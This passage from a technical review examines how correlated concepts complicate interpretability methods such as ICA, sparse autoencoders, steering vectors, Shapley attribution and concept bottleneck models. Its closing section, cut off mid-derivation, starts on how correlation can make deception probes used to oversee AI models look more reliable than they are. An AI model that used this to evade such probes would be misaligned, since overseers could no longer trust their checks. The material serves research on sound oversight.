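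Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on this fact. It assumes the data are a linear mixture of independent factors. It whitens the data, then searches for the rotation that makes the scores least Gaussian. Whitening does no harm here, because independent factors are already uncorrelated. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, explain that the mixture then determines the factors up to their order and scale, unless two or more of the factors are normal.

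### When varimax recovers true factors

Varimax does much the same thing. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) applies it to principal component scores instead of loadings. When the scores are whitened, varimax maximises the sum of their fourth powers, so it picks the rotation with the highest kurtosis. Rohe and Zeng prove that this recovers the true factors, up to order and sign, if the factors are independent and each has a kurtosis above 3. For the factors in the last column of the table, varimax would choose the worst possible angle, 45 degrees.

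This result gives Thurstone's simple structure a statistical justification. He checked his rotations by plotting pairs of factors and looking for "radial streaks" along the axes, with many points near zero. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. Varimax needs this condition, so looking for many zeros is also a way to check it. Their main example uses 300,000 New York Times articles, described by the words they contain. The principal components showed streaks that were not aligned with the axes, and varimax aligned them.

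The result offers less support for the usual practice with mental tests. Abilities are roughly normal in most samples, and *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) examines when varimax still works as the excess kurtosis shrinks towards zero. For nearly normal scores, the standard error of the kurtosis is about √(24/n), or 0.41 for the 145 people in Browne's analysis of the 24 tests, so a small departure from normality would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. Psychologists also usually rotate the loadings, and the theorem can cover these only if they behave like a large number of independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution. That is a poor description of loadings from 24 tests that researchers picked to measure particular abilities.

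### What fails when the factors correlate

Rohe and Zeng's own derivation shows where correlated factors cause trouble. If Z holds the true factor scores, with averages subtracted, and Σ is their covariance matrix, the principal component scores are proportional to

ZΣ^(−1/2)Rᵀ

where R is an unknown rotation. Varimax can undo R, but not the whitening by Σ^(−1/2). With uncorrelated factors, that whitening only rescales each factor. With correlated factors, even the rotation that fits them best gives axes that mix them, as in the earlier example of symmetric whitening. ICA has the same limitation, and more data would not help either method.

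Other assumptions can replace independence. One is that every factor has at least two anchor features, which are measured variables that depend on that factor alone. Moran and Aragam describe a method that uses this assumption and allows correlated factors, provided each factor's variance exceeds its covariance with any other. In the four-test example, vocabulary and reading would be the anchors for verbal ability, and arithmetic and number series the anchors for numerical ability. The correlation between the two factors must then be 0.75.

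In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to a million activations from each layer of three language models. The resulting axes had much higher kurtosis than random directions, and higher kurtosis than the directions of published SAEs. ICA searches for high-kurtosis axes, so the comparison mainly confirms that the search worked. The labels are more informative. Annotators examined 150 randomly chosen axes and could label 142 of them, 127 with high confidence. They also tested labels on new sentences. An axis labelled "after" responded strongly to that word in "The puppy ran after the ball" and hardly at all when "through" replaced it.

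ICA can find readable axes quickly, and Liu and Han recommend using it for this. But it whitens the data, so when two concepts are correlated, at most one of them can have an accurate axis.

### Disentanglement

Researchers who work with images faced the same problem in disentanglement, the search for a representation in which each coordinate follows one factor, such as an object's size. Their main tool was the variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Researchers usually assume that these numbers are independent and normal, the one case where rotation makes no difference. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that fitting such a model to unlabelled data cannot guarantee disentanglement, because models whose coordinates mix several factors can fit equally well.

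When factors are correlated, fitting the data can even favour the wrong axes. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of height and foot length. A model with one independent coordinate for each would generate tall people with tiny feet far too often. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, a model with independent coordinates can match such data perfectly only if its coordinates mix the factors.

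They then trained 2,880 VAEs without labels, using six methods, on data in which they controlled the correlation between two factors. The table shows how much the models mixed an object's size with the viewing angle in one set of artificial images. Higher scores mean more mixing.

| Correlation in the training images | Size and viewing angle | Typical other pair | Size and viewing angle, after using 100 labels |
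|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 | not reported |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 | not reported |

In a model trained with the strong correlation, one coordinate followed size and angle as they rose together, and another followed the difference between them, much like principal components. The effect was smaller in the other two image collections, where the strongest correlation gave scores of 0.17 and 0.20 for the correlated pair, against 0.13 and 0.16 for a typical pair.

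The last column shows one remedy. Träuble and colleagues labelled 100 images after training and used linear regression to predict the two factors from the two mixed coordinates. In another remedy, which needed no labels, they trained models on pairs of images that differed in a single unspecified factor. These models often separated the factors perfectly, although the pairs preserved the correlation.

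A linear model shows why pairs are so useful. If two inputs differ only in factor k, the difference between their activations is

h − h′ = (zₖ − zₖ′)aₖ

which points along that factor's direction however strongly the factors correlate. Park and colleagues' word pairs, such as "king" and "queen", rely on the same reasoning.

Later work on causal representation learning tries to recover both the factors and the causal relations between them, often with data from experiments. Moran and Aragam give the example of cells in which researchers have switched off particular genes. Such an intervention directly changes how one factor arises, but it can also affect factors that depend on it. If height influences foot length, an experiment that makes people taller also lengthens their feet, so the difference between the treated and untreated groups does not lie along the height axis alone. Researchers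 also may not know which factor an intervention directly changed.

### Feature hedging

Sparse autoencoders single out a set of axes without assuming that the features are independent. Yao and colleagues observe that a sparsity penalty on the individual scores rules out every way of mixing the features except reordering them and reversing their signs. The axes this penalty favors may still not be the right ones.

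In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show how an SAE with too few features mixes correlated concepts. They began with two perpendicular directions, f₁ and f₂, in a 50-dimensional space. Each was either absent or present at strength 1, and f₁ was present in a quarter of the inputs. They trained an SAE with one feature. Ideally, it would learn f₁ and ignore f₂.

| Chance of f₂ when f₁ is present | Chance of f₂ when f₁ is absent | What the SAE's feature learned |
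|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | f₁ alone |
| 20% | 0% | f₁ plus some f₂ |
| 20% | 10% | f₁ plus some f₂, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| 10% | 20% | f₁ minus some f₂ |

The feature was accurate when the directions f₁ and f₂ occurred independently. When f₂ never occurred without f₁, the feature's cosine with f₂ was about a quarter of its cosine with f₁.

The squared reconstruction error explains the mixing. Suppose that f₁ occurs alone in 30 per cent of inputs and together with f₂ in 10 per cent, and that the remaining inputs are empty. The SAE reads and rebuilds each input with a single vector of length 1, tilted from f₁ towards f₂ by an angle θ. The average squared error is

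0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The first term comes from inputs with f₁ alone, and the second from inputs with both. With no tilt, the error is 0.100, all from the missing f₂. A small tilt adds error proportional to θ² on inputs with f₁ alone and removes error proportional to θ on inputs with both, so some tilt always lowers the total error. The error is smallest, at 0.070, when the angle is 17 degrees. If we swap the two frequencies, so that f₁ and f₂ usually occur together, the best angle is 40 degrees. In both cases the best vector is the first principal component of the inputs, calculated without subtracting their averages.

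A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this example. Since f₂ never occurs alone, the tilt doesn't make the feature active more often. With an ordinary positive correlation, the penalty can help, because a tilted feature is also active on inputs that contain only f₂.

Chanin and colleagues then gave the SAE two features, one for each true direction. It recovered both directions, whether the correlation was positive or negative, even with a low sparsity penalty. So correlation did harm here only when the SAE had too few features. When one concept always implies the other, though, adding a second feature leads to absorption instead. Language models probably have more concepts than any SAE has features, so Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be the norm.

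#### Measuring hedging in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. If an old feature contains part of a concept that has no feature of its own, it should lose that part once the SAE gains a feature for the concept. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens (words or word fragments), added 64 new features and trained it on another 250 million. They also continued training a copy without the additions. For each old feature i, let δᵢ be the difference between its directions in the two versions. The hedging degree is the average over the old features of

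‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_random δᵢ‖

where P_new projects onto the space spanned by the 64 new directions and P_random onto the space spanned by 64 random ones. A value above zero means that the old features changed along the new directions more than chance would predict.

The SAEs tested on Gemma 2 2B had between 128 and 65,536 features. Hedging was far greater in those with 4,096 features or fewer and decreased with size, but it did not reach zero in any SAE. The decrease is stronger evidence than the failure to reach zero, because random directions are probably too lenient a comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new features and the changes in the old ones are likely to lie mainly in the directions with the most variation. The measure could therefore be somewhat positive without any hedging.

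In one case study, a single added feature came to respond to code that loads style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most of the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for the same purpose. This is what hedging predicts, although it is only one example.

Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than OrtSAE in the earlier comparison, but their smallest dictionaries hedge more because they have to rebuild the activations on their own. Giving each dictionary about 75 per cent of the weight of the next larger one produced better results on several tests than either an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE.

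### Do SAEs keep finding the same features?

If the data determined the features, training the same SAE twice should give the same result. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two vectors for reading the feature had a cosine of at least 0.7 and the two feature directions did too. The SAEs shared only 30 per cent of their 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent of their 32,768 features on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one.

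Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings, so another run may not find a feature even if it is readable. SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the scores were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of features active, and longer training increased the overlap between runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a statistic measured within a single training run, which it calls neighbor crowding, predicted stability better than any of five alternatives.

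#### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They suppose that a language model builds its activations from M features, with at most K active on any text, and that the features' directions are distinct enough for the active features to be recoverable. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs, in sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that no other exact description of the activations can use fewer than K active features per text, and that a description with fewer than M features in total must use at least 2K on some texts.

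The proof does not require the features to be independent or their directions to be perpendicular. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for both would keep most descriptions short, but describing a tree standing alone would take that word plus another meaning "no sidewalk", which is no shorter than having separate words for the tree and the sidewalk.

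A second theorem covers SAEs that have fewer than M features and only approximate the activations. If each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others, a good enough SAE recovers the most common features, and larger SAEs recover more of them. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers only on the order of √m features for an SAE of size m.

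In practice, far more features persisted. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions, whereas the median for principal components was 1 per cent. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* also reports features shared between SAEs trained on different embedding models.

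These figures are compatible with the 30 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found. Peng and colleagues started from small SAEs, which tend to contain common features, and looked for matches among up to 32 times as many candidates. Paulo and Belrose compared two equally large SAEs and required the reading vectors to match as well. Both studies found that frequently active features were often stable, although Paulo and Belrose also found some that appeared in only one run.

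Neither study tests for hedging, because a cosine threshold of 0.7 lets two directions about 45 degrees apart count as a match. The tilted vectors in the hedging example have cosines of 0.96 and 0.76 with f₁, so both would pass. Separate runs can also learn the same mixture, since the mixture minimises the error. Stability is good evidence that a feature does not depend on chance, but weaker evidence that it represents one concept.

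Concepts inside other concepts leave a further ambiguity, even in theory. If a corgi feature is active only when a dog feature is, then for any positive number λ

z_dog a_dog + z_corgi a_corgi = (z_dog + λz_corgi)a_dog + z_corgi(a_corgi − λa_dog)

The same activation can be written with the same features active but a different corgi direction. An SAE can learn which texts are about corgis, but sparsity alone cannot establish whether the corgi direction is perpendicular to the dog direction.

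### Can behaviour identify a steering vector?

A steering vector seems to have an advantage over these methods, because researchers can check that it changes the model's behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this check cannot single out a direction. For small changes, a vector v changes the model's output by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each activation. If another vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

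J(v + v₀) = Jv

and no behavioural test can distinguish v from v + v₀. The algebra is correct, but J depends on the prompt, so v₀ would have to be ineffective on every prompt for the two vectors to be fully interchangeable.

They tested the idea by steering Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B along five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, and then adding random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector. The average difference in trait scores was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which they count as negligible.

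However, the added vectors did affect the models. In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured changes in the models' raw scores for the next word. Steering Qwen towards formality moved these scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the added vector moved the scores more than the steering did (118.2 against 113.1).

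They point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length changed the scores more than adding a perpendicular one did. In Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector changed the scores 0.67 to 0.73 times as much as the replacement did. But a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the original, so the replacement moves the steering vector about √2 times as far as the addition does. That difference in distance alone predicts a ratio of 0.71. The ratios in Llama were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, so some directions may matter less there.

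The experiments therefore support the narrower conclusion that very different vectors can receive the same trait score while changing other parts of the output. This is still a problem for naming axes, because a vector that reliably makes text more formal may also contain much that is unrelated to formality.

### What settles the choice

The data can identify the axes only together with some further assumption or experiment, which differs from method to method.

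| Method | What identifies the axes | Can the concepts correlate? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariances alone | Nothing | Not applicable |
| ICA | Independent factors, at most one of them normal | No |
| Varimax on scores | Independent factors with heavy tails | No |
| Factor analysis with anchor features | At least two variables that depend on each factor alone | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders | Sparse features in varied combinations, and enough room to learn them | Yes, if each also occurs without the other |
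| VAEs with labels | Examples with known values of the factors | Yes |
| Pairs of inputs | Knowledge that only one factor differs within a pair | Yes |
| Steering judged by a trait score | Nothing, unless the score captures every relevant effect | Not applicable |

For two named concepts that correlate, pairs of inputs are usually the best choice because people can read the pairs and check whether anything else has changed. They cannot inspect a model's unknown factors to check whether those factors are independent. Someone has to think of a concept before writing pairs for it, so pairs cannot replace SAEs or ICA in the search for unexpected concepts, but they can be used to test what those methods find. If an SAE feature appears to represent formality, researchers can write the same message formally and informally and see whether the activations differ along that feature's direction.

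## How correlated concepts distort attribution

Attribution divides the credit for a network's output among concepts. For example, a teacher might learn that vocabulary accounts for 70 per cent of the variance in an automatic grader's scores and essay length for the other 30. When an output is a weighted sum of uncorrelated concepts, each concept accounts for a separate share of the variance. When the concepts correlate, some of the variance belongs to both, and the analyst needs a rule for dividing it.

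Suppose a network's output equals its score for concept A, and the network doesn't use a second concept, B. Both scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation over the inputs being analyzed is 0.8. An analyst who wants uncorrelated axes could keep A and reduce B to its remainder, the part that A doesn't predict. The analyst could also keep B and reduce A in the same way, or use symmetric whitening, which adjusts both equally. In the table, all axes have variance 1.

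| Axes | Output written in these axes | Share of axis A | Share of axis B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kept, B reduced | 1 × A + 0 × remainder of B | 100% | 0% |
| B kept, A reduced | 0.6 × remainder of A + 0.8 × B | 36% | 64% |
| Symmetric whitening | 0.89 × new A + 0.45 × new B | 80% | 20% |

The three rows describe the same network using different sets of uncorrelated axes. An axis's share of the credit is its squared correlation with the output, so the choice of axes determines the shares. The first two rows apply Gram-Schmidt in opposite orders, using scores instead of directions. After symmetric whitening, the axis named B gets 20 per cent only because it now correlates 0.45 with A.

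If the analyst leaves the axes correlated, the weights are 1 and 0, because the network uses only one of the concepts. If it used both, part of the variance would belong to them jointly, as with a test that loads on two correlated factors.

### Rules from regression

Statisticians have the same problem when the predictors in a regression are correlated. *High-Dimensional Regression and Variable Selection Using CAR Scores* (Zuber and Strimmer, 2010) reviews several measures of a predictor's importance and proposes using the squared correlations between the output and the symmetrically whitened predictors. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025) assigns the importance of the whitened axes back to the original variables. This table applies five such measures to the example.

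| Rule | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation with the output | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| Explained variance lost by dropping the concept | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Regression weight times correlation | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Symmetric whitening | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Symmetric whitening, passed back to the concepts | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

In the last row, B receives a fifth of axis A's credit and four fifths of axis B's, because those are its squared correlations with the two axes. The third rule gives the answer most people would expect here, but Zuber and Strimmer point out that it can produce negative importance in other cases.

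Du and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on the goal. Someone deciding which concepts to measure should ask how much accuracy they would lose by dropping one, and by that test B is redundant. Someone who wants to know which measurements contain predictive information can reasonably credit both. But this second goal is about how concepts relate to the outcome in a population. Crediting B with 32 per cent is wrong as a description of what the network uses, because changing B alone would never change the output.

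### Two versions of the Shapley value

The best-known rule for crediting features in a single prediction comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among cooperating players. The analyst reveals the features one at a time, credits each with the change in the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. As Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, explain, no other division has all of these properties:

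- The credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.
- Two features that contribute equally get equal credit.
- A feature that contributes nothing gets nothing.
- If a model is the sum of two models, the credits add up too.

Attribution methods can compute the expected output in two ways when some features are unknown. The interventional version draws the unknown features from their overall distribution, regardless of the known values. The conditional version draws them only from cases that match the known values.

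In the example, let an input have scores a and b. If B comes first, someone who knows only b expects this output:

interventional: E[A] = 0

conditional: E[A | B = b] = 0.8b

The second line assumes that B predicts A linearly. If B comes second, it adds nothing because A has already determined the output. Averaging over the two orders gives B a value of 0 and A a value of a in the interventional version. In the conditional version, B gets 0.4b and A gets a − 0.4b.

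| Scores on A and B | Output | Interventional credit for A and B | Conditional credit for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | −0.4, 0.4 |
| 1, −1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1.4, −0.4 |

In the second row, the conditional version gives two opposite influences even though the output is exactly average. This makes sense as an account of prediction, because someone who knew only B would have expected an output of 0.8, and learning A would have corrected that expectation. Over all inputs, the covariance of 0.4B with the output is 0.32, the same share that B received in the last row of the previous table.

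### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP, a widely used software package for computing Shapley values, defined them with conditional expectations but calculated them as if the features were independent, which gives the interventional version. Aas and colleagues considered this shortcut a mistake that "may give very wrong explanations", and developed better estimates of the conditional version. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) replied that the shortcut was right and the definition was wrong.

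Janzing and colleagues' main example has two features that are always equal, both 0 or both 1, and a model that outputs the first. When both are 1, the output is half a unit above average, and conditional attribution splits that difference equally between the feature the model uses and the copy it doesn't use. They distinguish a real person's properties from the numbers someone enters into a program. Anyone can change one entry and leave the others alone, so how the properties are related in the world doesn't matter for explaining the program.

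This is consistent with the rule that a feature that contributes nothing gets zero attribution. The rule applies to the game of revealing features, in which the copy does contribute information, so it doesn't guarantee zero attribution for an input the model doesn't use.

Defenders of the conditional version object that the interventional one evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. In the running example, it would combine A = 2 with B = −2, although A = 2 is six standard deviations from the value that B = −2 predicts. This is harmless when the output is linear, but a neural network may respond to such inputs in ways that never occur in practice, and the attribution would reflect those responses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) takes this objection seriously but adds that the conditional version needs a further model of how the features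 depend on each other, and that this model can also be wrong.

Assuming that features are independent can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues studied a model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank transactions, which they sorted into twelve groups of related features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk the most under their method, which accounts for dependence between features, lowered it the most under the independence assumption.

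Neither side's experiments settle which version is right, because each side measured errors against the version it favored, which gave its own method an advantage. Aas and colleagues used the conditional values, and in one simulation with ten features their best method reduced the average error from 1.18 to 0.20. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and used each feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which is the interventional value.

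Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, propose choosing the attribution method according to the explanation's purpose. Rejected loan applicants want to know what would change the bank's decision, so their explanation should be true to the model. In a test on real loan data, setting an applicant's features to their averages reduced the predicted risk much faster when the order came from the interventional values than when it came from the observational ones. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change this substitution produces.

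In Chen, Janizek and colleagues' other case, a scientist wants to find the genes that determine how a cancer responds to a drug. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. The conditional values spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. A regression that spreads its own weights over correlated genes also recovered more of them, and it took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional values took six hours to compute.

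The conditional version can also reveal proxies. It gave credit to body mass index in a linear model of mortality that left the index out, because the index correlated with features such as waist circumference. If B were a protected attribute, the value of 0.4b would show that the output varies with it. An auditor could learn the same thing from the correlation between B and the output, which does not suggest that the model uses B.

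A loan applicant may also be unable to change one feature without affecting others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) therefore accounts for the causal relations between features in the world. If the correlation in the running example arises because B causes A, B gets 0.4b. If A causes B, or a third factor causes both, B gets nothing. This version answers the applicant's question better than the other two, but it requires knowing the causal relations.

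Chen, Janizek and colleagues hope that re-expressing a model in independent factors will end the trade-off, because the two versions agree when the features are independent. In the running example, the analyst would still have to decide which axes are right. If the output is written in terms of B and the remainder of A, it is 0.8 × B plus 0.6 × the remainder, and (for normal scores) both versions credit B with 0.8b. This is twice the earlier conditional value, even though the network doesn't use B. If the output is instead written in terms of A and the remainder of B, both versions give the remainder of B zero credit.

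Aas and colleagues suggest a more modest remedy of reporting one total for each group of dependent features. In the example, A and B together get the whole output under either version. The reader learns less about each concept but isn't misled about the pair.

### Concept vectors that inherit influence

To attribute an output to a concept using concept activation vectors, the analyst finds a direction for the concept in the network's activation space and measures how well it lines up with the gradient of the output, the direction that raises the output fastest. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) gives an example from image classification, where this method linked the concept "female" to the class "apron".

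A correlated concept can create such a link on its own, because its vector can overlap with another concept's. Erogullari and colleagues removed this overlap by making concept vectors perpendicular. Suppose the network stores correlated concepts A and B along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the output rises only along A's direction. A vector computed from how the activations change with B equals (0.8, 1), so it contains some A, just as the beard vector contained some necktie. Its cosine with the gradient is 0.62, so B appears influential. Training a classifier to recognise B doesn't always avoid the overlap. If B's coordinate contains noise with variance 0.36, the best linear predictor of B also points along (0.8, 1), because A then helps to predict B.

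Labroo and colleagues applied the method to two systems that grade spoken English. One uses the language model BERT and takes only a transcript as input. The other uses the speech model Whisper and also takes the recording. Human examiners had scored the speakers from 0 to 6. The table gives the average cosine distance between each concept vector and the gradient. A value of 1 means no sensitivity, and values below 1 mean the concept raises the predicted score. The BERT columns refer to two successive layers near the output, and A2 is a basic level on the European language scale.

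| Concept | Gap in human scores | BERT, earlier layer | BERT, later layer | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level A2 or higher | 2.51 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| First language Dutch | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| First language Gujarati | −0.45 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Female | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.02 |

In BERT's later layer, being Dutch seems to raise the score almost as much as speaking better English. Labroo and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which Dutch speakers do score higher. The Dutch vector therefore probably encodes a good deal about proficiency. The measurement can't show whether the grader also favours Dutch speakers over other speakers who are equally proficient. An analyst could test this by computing the vector from speakers with the same human score. The value of 1.11 for women means little, because the classifier behind it was right only 51.8 per cent of the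 time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A concept can also be easy to read from a network's activations without affecting the network's output. A classifier recognised Dutch speakers with 88.5 per cent accuracy from the Whisper grader's activations and 65.6 per cent from BERT's later layer, but the Whisper grader was much less sensitive than BERT to whether a speaker was Dutch.

Labroo and colleagues also computed the vectors from SAE features. In BERT's later layer, the Dutch value rose from 0.52 to 0.92. They interpret this as the SAE weakening the signal, but the change could also mean that the new vector contains less proficiency. The signal didn't weaken uniformly, since the value for level A2 rose less, from 0.46 to 0.67, and the value for the higher level B2 fell from 0.76 to 0.68. We can't tell which vector is more accurate without knowing the grader's true sensitivity to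 Dutch.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model should make attribution easy. It predicts scores for a set of named concepts from the input, then predicts the output from those scores alone. Users can see which concepts mattered, correct a wrong score, and watch the output change.

Researchers call it leakage when a concept score carries information that its name doesn't suggest. Suppose the bottleneck in the running example has room only for B. The true B explains 64 per cent of the output's variance. Training also rewards accurate outputs, so the network might learn a score proportional to A + B. That score correlates 0.95 with B, so it passes as a good measure of B, but it explains 90 per cent of the output's variance. A user would then attribute A's effect to B.

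*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage with concepts that contained no information about the correct label. A model that passed on continuous concept scores still classified accurately. When the researchers reduced each score to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 0.5, as it should. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns this comparison into a definition:

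leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ the continuous scores, and H the remaining uncertainty. Leakage is how much the continuous scores reduce uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows the yes-or-no concepts.

Uncorrelated axes do not prevent leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that, with concept whitening, a single axis could still encode several concepts. The axes could also still be statistically dependent, as are the two coordinates of weekdays arranged in a circle. The paper recommends minimising all statistical dependence between the axes, but warns that an axis could encode several concepts even if the concepts were independent.

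Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) note in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* that image labels usually record whether a concept is present but not where, so it is unclear whether a model has used the concept itself or something else in the picture. They found that high correlation makes this problem worse, because the model is more likely to confuse the concepts. Changing the weights in the training objective showed some promise as a remedy.

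High concept accuracy is therefore weak evidence against leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a more direct test. The researchers rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, then try to predict the label from only the least correlated ones, once with the true values and once with the model's scores. If the model's scores predict the label better, they contain information that belongs to other concepts.

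*Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) found that correcting a model's concepts improved accuracy more when the concepts were more strongly correlated, presumably because correcting one concept also gives the model information about others. This complicates attribution, because when correcting one concept changes the output, the model may be using that concept only as a clue to another.

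Some researchers defend leakage, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) indicates. In the running example, a bottleneck that contains only B can explain at most 64 per cent of the output without leakage. A user who mainly wants good predictions may accept leakage, but the score on B then no longer explains those predictions.

### Scores for finding features

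Researchers often search an SAE for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones are active when it occurs. They then steer with those features or ablate them (set them to zero). Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that a feature's activity during a behaviour may be a poor guide to the effect of steering with it or ablating it. In their simplest example, two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts that raising it by one unit will raise the output by one unit, but the true effect is zero. With a correlation of 0.8, as in the running example, the probe on B would predict an increase of 0.8, and the true effect would still be zero.

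They also prove a more general limit. Ordinary prompts vary the activations in only some directions. Two models can give the same output on all of these prompts and still respond differently to a change in one of the other directions, so no correlation, probe or other score computed from ordinary prompts can determine the effect of steering in that direction. The problem is less severe when A and B have a correlation of 0.8, because they sometimes differ, and a regression on both would recover the weights of 1 and 0.

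Guo and colleagues compared probes with interventions in four language models. Their alternative to the probe uses the gradient. If steering or ablation changes the activations H by Δ, the expected effect on the output F is approximately

E[Δᵀ∇F(H)]

For directions chosen by a version of Du and colleagues' importance measure, changing the feature alone typically had only 2.8 to 4.6 per cent of the effect the probe implied. Part of the gap arose from correlation, because other activations change along with the feature in ordinary prompts but not when a researcher changes it alone. At least as much arose because the output doesn't depend linearly on the activations.

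The gradient closely matched the effects of small steering steps, as expected from calculus. For ablations of single features, it predicted the correct direction of change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probe. The probe's figures are low partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. In Guo and colleagues' 28 comparisons, the gradient ranked the candidate with the largest steering effect first 16 times, the importance measure 3 times and the probe once. With steps five times a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient also became unreliable for most features.

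Effects can differ greatly between prompts even when their average is accurate. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual SAE features, each in many contexts, and compared how the output changed. Few features had a consistent effect. The effects were especially varied for features involved in copying or following a rule, because the correct answer changed with each prompt.

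Correlation can also make interventions on the input fail. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which tests whether language models explain their answers faithfully, warns that when researchers delete a person's race from a question, the model may still infer it from the name. The researchers would then wrongly conclude that race had no influence. Replacing one race with another is more reliable, because the model can use the stated race.

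### What an attribution report should disclose

A report should first state what its numbers measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper with Shapley values name the version it computes. For separated axes, readers also need to know the separation method, the order of separation if it matters, and how strongly each new axis correlates with the concept it is named after. Without that correlation, readers could not tell that the axis labelled "A" in the first table, which has a 36 per cent share, correlates only 0.6 with concept A.

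Any report on correlated concepts should give their correlations and describe the inputs used to calculate them. For a concept vector, it should also state how accurately the vector identifies the concept and how the outcome differs between inputs with and without the concept, as Labroo and colleagues did. For a concept bottleneck model, it should include a test for leakage.

To support a claim about what would happen if a concept changed, researchers need to intervene on the concept and report the size of the intervention and how much its effect varies across prompts. Guo and colleagues suggest also reporting how much of the change lies outside the variation found in ordinary prompts. In their data, which had at most eleven prompts per comparison, nearly all of the change lay outside that variation.

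In the running example, it would be enough to report that the output has weight 1 on A and 0 on B, and that the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 over these inputs. A reader could calculate every share in the first two tables from those numbers, but could not tell from B's 20 per cent share alone whether the network uses B at all.

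## How correlated concepts distort oversight claims

People who oversee AI systems use probes, erasure and factor analysis to find out whether a model is deceiving them, whether a concept they tried to remove is gone, and how one model's behaviour differs from another's. Correlated concepts can make all of these methods look more reliable than they are.

Suppose a developer trains a probe for deception (A) on examples in which a deceptive model is usually also disobeying an instruction (B). The probe could end up reading A + B in equal parts. If both concepts have variance 1 and their correlation is r, the probe's correlation with deception is

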